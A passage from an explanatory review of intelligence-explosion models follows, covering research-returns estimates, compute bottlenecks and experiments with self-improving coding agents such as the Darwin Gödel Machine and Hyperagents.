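With *n* = 0.9, the loop doesn't fit neatly into either of Yudkowsky's outcomes, petering out or going "foom." Its percentage growth keeps falling, but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in ten years, which would be enough to transform the world if anything like it happened. The self-sustaining threshold only separates growth that slows from growth that speeds up, so a loop below it can still produce large changes.

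### What infinity means in a model

A vertical asymptote is a date that a curve approaches as it rises without limit. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes AI capability will do this. Their proponents mean that such a curve might fit part of the real path better than an exponential would, until something the equation leaves out takes over. In the worked example, a curve that fitted only until year 9 would still cover a ten-billionfold increase. If progress then levelled off, the model would have been right about almost everything people cared about, despite being wrong about the last year.

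A quantity can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 10,000, and then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 10,000 to infinity, while the success rate only goes from 99% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of task a model can reliably complete, behaves somewhat like this. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

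Whether AI progress counts as exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, as it does with chess ratings. Whether progress has a vertical asymptote depends less on the scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that rises without limit as the quantity does. Two researchers who disagree about whether to plot capability or its logarithm should therefore agree about whether the curve has an asymptote, though they may still disagree about whether it is faster than exponential.

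### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard model, everything above *n* = 1 leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from choosing a power of *A* and is not true of accelerating growth in general. He replaces *A*^*n* with any function *f*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). At level *A*, a small rise d*A* takes d*A*/*f*(*A*) years. The time needed to get from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

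*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

As long as *f* stays above zero, the curve has a vertical asymptote exactly when this total is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*^1.1, starting from *A* = 1, the total is ten years, as in the worked example.

With *f*(*A*) = *A*², each doubling of *A* takes half as long as the one before. Starting from 1, the doublings take ½, ¼, ⅛ … of a year, so infinitely many fit into one year. With *f*(*A*) = *A* · log *A*, the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ …. The sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long.

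Growth of this second kind is doubly exponential. Starting from *A* = 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four, but it remains finite on every date. Ord suggests how such growth might arise. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log *A* because each benefits a little from the others' work, their total contribution is proportional to *A* · log *A*. He concedes that the range of functions between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily move the loop outside that range.

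A rising growth rate does not necessarily mean that *A* is approaching an asymptote. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard model would suggest an asymptote, but the growth rate could keep rising by ten percentage points every month indefinitely without *A* becoming infinite. Measuring how strongly progress responds to *A* today cannot settle the question either, because the total time depends on *f* at every level that AI has yet to reach. Ord treats a measured response above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

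### Why the length of a generation matters so much

In the equations so far, improvement is continuous, and every small gain in efficiency goes straight back into research. In practice, gains come in steps, because a laboratory has to have an idea, test it, train a model and put the model to work before the improvement can help with the next one. Ord therefore also works out what happens when *A* changes once per generation.

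With d*A*/d*t* = *A*² and a start at 1, the continuous model reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds *A*² at the end, *A* is 2 after the first year, and then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations can finish by then and each one adds a finite amount. That would still be true if *A*² were replaced with something that grows even faster, or if generations were shorter, as long as they had some minimum length, such as an hour.

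An asymptote becomes possible if generations keep getting shorter without any minimum, as they do in Chalmers's speed explosion. If they take 1, ½, ¼ … years, their lengths sum to 2, so capability becomes infinite after two years even if each generation adds only one unit. If they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years, the sum has no limit and there is no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote requires only that the generation times have a finite sum and that capability grow without bound. It therefore depends mostly on how quickly the generations shorten, and very little on how much each achieves.

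Nobody expects generations to shrink like that for long. In the series that sums to 2, the tenth generation would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. An AI agent can already rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, the agent will probably soon run out of useful changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process could take decades. Ord thinks AI might shorten each of these times considerably before they reach some minimum.

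If so, and if each generation improves AI by a similar percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, while humans do the research. It accelerates as AI shortens the generations, then settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as AI approaches a limit, which could be the best possible algorithm or only the best one the starting system could find. This account is more believable than a curve heading for infinity, but it is hardly reassuring, since Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

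### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, *A* measures how efficiently AI researchers use compute. When *A* doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many of them, or the same number at twice the speed, but they are no more intelligent. Ord therefore says that the equations describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Economists chose efficiency because they can measure compute, while intelligence has no agreed unit.

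He regards the result as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought faster progress. This is reasonable if, as the model assumes, the researchers are good at every part of the job from the start. If they are weak at choosing problems, a laboratory that runs a million of them will find the same weakness in each one. Even unlimited efficiency might not fix this, because current training methods work best where a program can check the answers.

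The term *L*^*λ* also implies that a large enough *L* makes progress arbitrarily fast, whatever the value of *λ*. In July 2026 the economist Phil Trammell argued that this can't be right, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. In AI research, too, a training run contains calculations that depend on earlier ones, and more chips only allow more runs side by side. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds to the model the technology for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. Trammell gives Anthropic's work on teams of agents as an example. In this model, progress depends on the number of researchers or on this technology, whichever is scarcer.

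Three outcomes are possible when research returns would otherwise be high enough for an explosion:

- If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than AI technology in general, an explosion happens, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

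Solomonoff, by contrast, wrote in an afterthought to his 1985 paper that his model probably underestimated the machines. Two human scientists can exchange only what they can put into words, whereas every part of a large machine could have access to everything in the other parts. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive, which amounts to a *λ* above 1.

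These two views are compatible. Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and records immediately. He expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together, followed by a new ceiling. He adds that copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

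Nobody has measured the ceiling. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. His argument shows that past growth rates alone can't establish an explosion, because they come from a time when researchers were scarce. Without data from such tests, it doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely.

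### The threshold as a stability boundary

The standard model has no delay between an improvement and its effect on research, and it assumes that laboratories put everything their AI systems produce to use. Burtsev's model, published in September 2026, drops both assumptions. With his symbol for baseline productivity changed to *b*, his equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *b* · *f*(*x*) · e^*Φ*, with *Φ* evaluated at the capability of *τ* years ago

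Here *x* is research capability, measured as the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, so equal steps in *x* are equal percentage reductions in cost. The function *f*(*x*) is research productivity at each level of capability before any help from AI, and *Φ* (phi) is the help from AI. The delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity is *τ* (tau).

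Burtsev then asks what happens to a small, unexpected improvement. Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Because it has used up some of the easier ideas, further progress is a little harder, and *σ* (sigma) measures how much harder. After the delay, its better AI also makes research more productive. The potential size of this benefit is *a*, but some of it gets lost in testing, review and deployment, so that only a fraction *χ* (chi) reaches the next system. The laboratory's lead grows if the benefit outweighs the extra difficulty:

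*χ* · *a* / *σ* > 1

This ratio is Burtsev's reproduction number. When it is below 1, the lead shrinks, and the laboratory ends up close to where it would have been without the lucky discovery. When it is above 1, the lead keeps widening. Engineers call a threshold like this a stability boundary, because a system on one side of it returns to its course after a small push, while a system on the other side keeps moving away.

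Suppose *a* is 3 and *σ* is 2. If half of the potential benefit survives, the ratio is 0.75. If the laboratory reorganises its testing and review so that 80% survives, the ratio rises to 1.2, and the laboratory has crossed the boundary without changing its AI models. In Burtsev's model, more money or staff would leave the ratio the same, because they would both use up easy ideas faster and speed up the benefits from better AI.

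Burtsev's model has the same threshold as the standard model when there is no delay and nothing gets lost. If *x* is the logarithm of *A*, the standard equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *k* · e^(−*βx*) · e^(*λx*). The hardening *σ* is then *β*, the surviving benefit *χ* · *a* is *λ*, and the reproduction number is *λ*/*β*, the research returns. Burtsev's version is more useful for a real laboratory because it shows that research returns estimated for an ideal loop can be well above 1 while the actual loop's reproduction number is below 1.

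The delay doesn't move the boundary, but it limits how fast a lead can grow beyond it. However fast the research goes, the lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double. If the delay were three months, it would take at least five.

The calculation also works for several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither laboratory would sustain the process alone, but the two together would, because the factors add up to 1.1.

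### Crossing the boundary for a while

All these conditions describe the loop at one moment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, causing "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, a spurt ends when the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. If the code running on the chips already achieves half of the speed the chips allow, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

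Burtsev builds the eventual slowdown into his model. He assumes that each research paradigm, such as today's way of training neural networks, has a limit that capability can approach but not pass. As capability nears it, *σ* rises towards infinity and the reproduction number drops below 1 again. A new paradigm could move the limit and start another period of amplification.

He simulates this with a half-year delay and different strengths of feedback. In the simulation, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is halfway to the limit and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way. He sets the pace so that research without AI feedback would reach AGI in 2050, in line with expert surveys.

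| Strength of feedback, *a* | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Feedback that never crosses the boundary still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the middle row, the loop is above the boundary only briefly and falls below it well before AGI, but the head start is permanent. The strongest feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to about half a year.

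Burtsev doesn't offer these figures as forecasts. He chose the positions of both milestones, and he assumed that research gets so much harder near the limit that the second stretch takes three times as long as the first even without feedback. This assumption added much of the time that feedback then saves. The simulations show that modest differences in when AGI arrives can accompany enormous differences in what follows. Which row is closest to reality depends on how strong the feedback is and how fast research gets harder, and Burtsev knew of no direct estimate of either.

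## Research returns and the limit of computing power (2017–2026)

Economists have long estimated research returns (*r*) for other technologies. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists circulated in 2017 and published in 2020. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity rose by 1.41% a year while research effort rose by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27, and the economists' preferred calculation gives about 0.32. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. If AI research worked the same way, full automation would bring a burst of progress that soon slowed.

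Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the same figures and got a similar *r*, but found that the data support it only weakly. Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for distinguishing *λ* from *β*. By the usual statistical standards, the data can't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. There are good reasons from outside the data to think it did, and anyone who accepts them can still use the estimate.

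### Returns in software

Research seems to yield higher returns in software than in the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings of computing power, and measured research effort by the number of test runs per day. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, but that method works only when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

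A test run is an experiment, so the Stockfish figure reflects the returns to experiments at least as much as the returns to researchers. For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers in each.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
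| Programs that solve logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Each row rests on a single average rate of improvement, so the results depend partly on what Erdil and colleagues assumed before they looked at the data. The rate for logical formulas is especially rough because it combines the familiar two-year doubling of hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Even so, *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes its default *r* for software, 1.25, from these results.

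Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% ranges lies wholly above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged the central estimates to get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, and assumed that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

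That speed depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.4 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, as if they never got in each other's way. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 0.5, the calculation gives almost four years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the most detailed argument for a high *r*. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They multiply it by perhaps two for improvements it leaves out, such as better post-training and faster ways of running a model, and perhaps by two again because new models can do new things as well as do old things more efficiently. Their best guess is an *r* between 1 and 4. But researchers had more compute every year in all the historical data, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop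 that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

These adjustments are informed guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before, and if it is 2, each takes about 30% less time. But software can improve a lot even when progress is slowing. In one of Forethought's examples, where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

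The true value could also be higher or lower for other reasons. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates for AI measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it can operate one. Nobody knows whether research yields equal gains in both. Counting authors also misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas AI researchers borrow. In the other direction, as Ord noted, counting researchers leaves out what more intelligent ones could add.

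### When more researchers can't replace experiments

Suppose AI gives a laboratory a thousand times as much research labour overnight, but no more chips. If careful thought can substitute for experiments, the researchers could choose better experiments, catch mistakes in them before they run, and learn more from each result. If they can't learn anything without running large experiments, most of them will be waiting to use the same computers.

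Economists describe the range between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table uses their standard formula to show research output as a multiple of its original level. The calculation assumes that labour and compute are equally important at the start and that compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
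|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below an elasticity of 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. In an example from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would still fit a decade of progress into four months, but a loop with such a ceiling can't keep accelerating if ideas also get harder to find.

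### The same data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI research. They collected wages, staff numbers, compute use and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute got much cheaper relative to staff over the period, which let them estimate how strongly the companies shifted towards compute in response.

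The companies shifted a great deal between labour and compute, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. The two would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models and are limited by how many of these a laboratory can run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

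The same data can support both answers. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, while the newest models need a hundred times as many calculations to train. An experiment the size of the newest model then costs ten times as much, even though compute is cheaper. If a laboratory now spends a larger share of its budget on compute, under the first approach it is buying more of a cheap substitute for staff, while under the second it is paying more for something it can't do without.

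The data can't settle which approach is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one unit of compute for research for every three it used for training. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed the same, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. The first estimate is fragile too. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1, when they calculated the price of compute in another way, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

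How much researchers can learn from small experiments therefore matters most. Forethought notes that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. But if researchers have to test ideas at the size of the newest model, and the laboratory uses its better algorithms to make that model more capable, it can run no more full-size tests than before. Whitfill and Wu add that learning from small experiments doesn't change their result if researchers could always do it equally well. To change the result, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

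### Algorithms that need scale

Past algorithmic progress may have depended on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements to language models one at a time. Most gave small savings, about the same for small and large models, that together came to less than a factor of ten. Two changes, both of which save far more compute in large models than in small ones, accounted for 88% of the total gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

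An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), had attributed only about 20% of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. It estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, out of a total reduction of about 20,000-fold over nine years. But if the transformer's advantage grows with scale, no single factor can describe it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the newer work implies that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to nearly a hundredfold for the largest models and less than eightfold for small ones.

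Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. A shortage of chips could therefore make these improvements harder to discover and leave a laboratory unable to use them, which would hinder a self-improvement loop with fixed compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

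They also offer the reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because those were the models they were building. With no prospect of more chips, laboratories would have looked for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, and it means that we can't tell from history how much progress is possible at a fixed scale. But nobody has seen a leading laboratory work this way, so the reply isn't evidence that such progress would be fast. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from smaller experiments to the scale of 2023 models.

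### Putting the numbers together

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates in September 2026. They count staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers together as research effort. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop then becomes a product:

research returns × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Pretraining algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so this analysis sets research returns at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Each extra point takes about 15% more training compute or, the analysis assumes, 15% better algorithms. With research returns of 1, making algorithms 15%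 better takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%.

Nobody has measured this effect directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had given them a fourfold uplift. They spread this uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gave about 9% per point. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

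That conclusion depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when gains beyond pretraining are included. With that figure, research returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below their rough estimate of 9%. But 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their own uplift and staff time is only part of research effort. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

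The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The calculation makes it unlikely that the loop was far above the threshold during this period, but it can't show how far below the threshold the loop was. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, which the evidence on scale calls into question.

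### Work that stays slow

Even if research returns are high enough, some parts of AI development may not speed up with the rest. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and however many AI researchers a laboratory has, it cannot use the model until training is finished. Forethought replies that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with the equivalent of ten times as much compute. It could also keep improving a finished model through post-training. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Their conclusion is reasonable if training times can keep shrinking, but Ord's argument about a minimum generation time applies here too.

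More chips would ease most of these problems. The world's stock of AI computing power was doubling about every seven months in 2026, but new factories and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop to their model, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This loop can help push the system past the threshold even when the software loop is too weak by itself, but it is slower and depends on investors and local politics. Opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

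People may also remain better at some of the work. By Amdahl's law, if they still have to do a tenth of it, research can go at most ten times as fast. If better AI then halves the human share, the limit rises to twenty times. Progress can therefore keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a rule that every 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. By design, the model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. Chan and colleagues cite similar work, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

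Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduces the need for such text in mathematics and programming. It could also work for parts of AI research, since an agent can make a change and measure whether training got faster. But in biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

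### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the existing data will achieve little and that researchers should run experiments instead. The most direct experiment would be to give teams at an AI company randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among their requests to the laboratories. They acknowledge that it would be expensive and suggest replacing the human researchers with AI agents to make it cheaper.

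Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers might not be very informative. With the formula used in the table above, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. A manager's guess could easily miss that difference, even though an elasticity of 0.5 rules out a sustained software explosion in most models and an elasticity of 2 allows one. Asking about tenfold changes would be much more informative, because ten times the labour alone would multiply output by 1.8 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2.

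In a related test, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix, METR gave AI agents increasing amounts of money to spend on making NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. From interviews with human contributors to the same project, METR estimated that people's labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that running agents for longer adds little, at least on a task that many people have already worked on. The test doesn't show whether labour can replace experiments, because the agents' budget covered both their own running costs and the chips for their tests.

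## AI agents put to work on AI research (2023–2026)

METR's NanoGPT test is one of many experiments in which researchers have had AI agents try to improve AI. In some, an agent can change its own code. In others, it works towards a measurable goal such as faster training, or tries to answer an open research question.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

STOP, from 2023, was one of the first self-improvers built on a language model. As *Dalek* (2026) describes it, STOP starts with an improver, a program that uses a language model to raise the scores of other programs, and then runs the improver on its own code. STOP couldn't change the language model, but its success depended on which one it used. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

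Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program, called its scaffold or harness, but not the model. Each round works like this:

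1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it passes this first stage, 50 more.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

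After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were sensible but ordinary. For example, agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Keeping the weaker agents helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

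To test whether the agents were also getting better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off. The later agents were therefore better at making improvements than the original, as RSI requires. Later rounds did not necessarily bring faster improvement than earlier ones, because the agents' greater skill may only have made up for the remaining improvements being harder to find. One run took about two weeks, and the experiment did not test whether a longer one would have kept gaining.

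The best scaffold also worked with models it hadn't been developed for, raising the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%. Better models have since scored much higher on the benchmark. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview's score as 93.9%. That progress came largely from training new models, the part of the process that the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change.

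Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) runs a similar cycle on programs other than itself. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster methods for multiplying matrices and with improvements to the circuits of a production chip. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. A 1% saving lets Google train the next model with about 1% more compute, which alone is unlikely to help AlphaEvolve find another saving of the same size.

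### Improving the improver

Most successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine keep its cycle and change one part. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a more fundamental change by letting the system modify its own method of self-improvement. In the original system, a fixed procedure written by people determined what each parent worked on. That system could get better at improving itself only because its test and its method of self-improvement were both programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for instance, wouldn't get better at rewriting its own code as a result. A hyperagent is a single program with one part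 that does the task and another that can modify the whole program, including itself.

The hyperagents learned to predict which papers a conference had accepted and to design reward functions for training simulated robots. Over 100 rounds, their accuracy on papers they hadn't seen rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing system designed by people. The starting score is misleading because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format. But a version in which the part that makes modifications stayed fixed had a median score of zero after the same number of rounds.

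The most informative experiment tested whether the modifying part had learned anything general. Zhang and colleagues froze modifiers that had developed on papers and robots, then gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent for an unfamiliar task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original modifier largely failed, as did modifiers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to papers and robots. The modifiers from the hyperagent runs produced much better graders. They had acquired useful techniques, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked.

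A later modifier got further than an earlier one with the same number of attempts. This is the clearest demonstration among these systems of the "recursive gain" that *From Grind to Grasp* asks for. The gain may be smaller than it looks, though, because the initial grader also scored zero for using the wrong format, so a modifier that had learned to check the format could make easy early progress. RSI would also need such gains to continue from one generation to the next. *Hyperagents* describes self-accelerating improvement as a long-term goal and says the results don't establish it.

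| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Did later rounds improve faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The model and the measure of success | Not shown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents | Not shown, though later agents were better modifiers than the first |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs chosen by people, including training code | The tests that score each version | Not shown |
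| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including the procedure for changing it | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents | Not shown, though evolved modifiers got further in 50 attempts |

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers a theory of when such systems stall. If the set of changes that an agent can find and check stays the same, and there is a limit to how good the result can be, each round eventually yields less. An agent can avoid this only if the set keeps growing, which can happen even when the model is frozen. For example, if some of an agent's tests fail at random, it can't tell whether certain changes work. If it writes a script that makes the tests reliable, it can check those changes in every later round.

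A frozen model therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop will stall, but in practice the gains have been limited. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents evolve their own harnesses, the improvements are unreliable and expensive, and they transfer inconsistently. This fits Ord's expectation that an agent will soon run out of useful changes if its model stays the same.

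### Research with a set goal

To get past that limit, agents have to improve how models are trained. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

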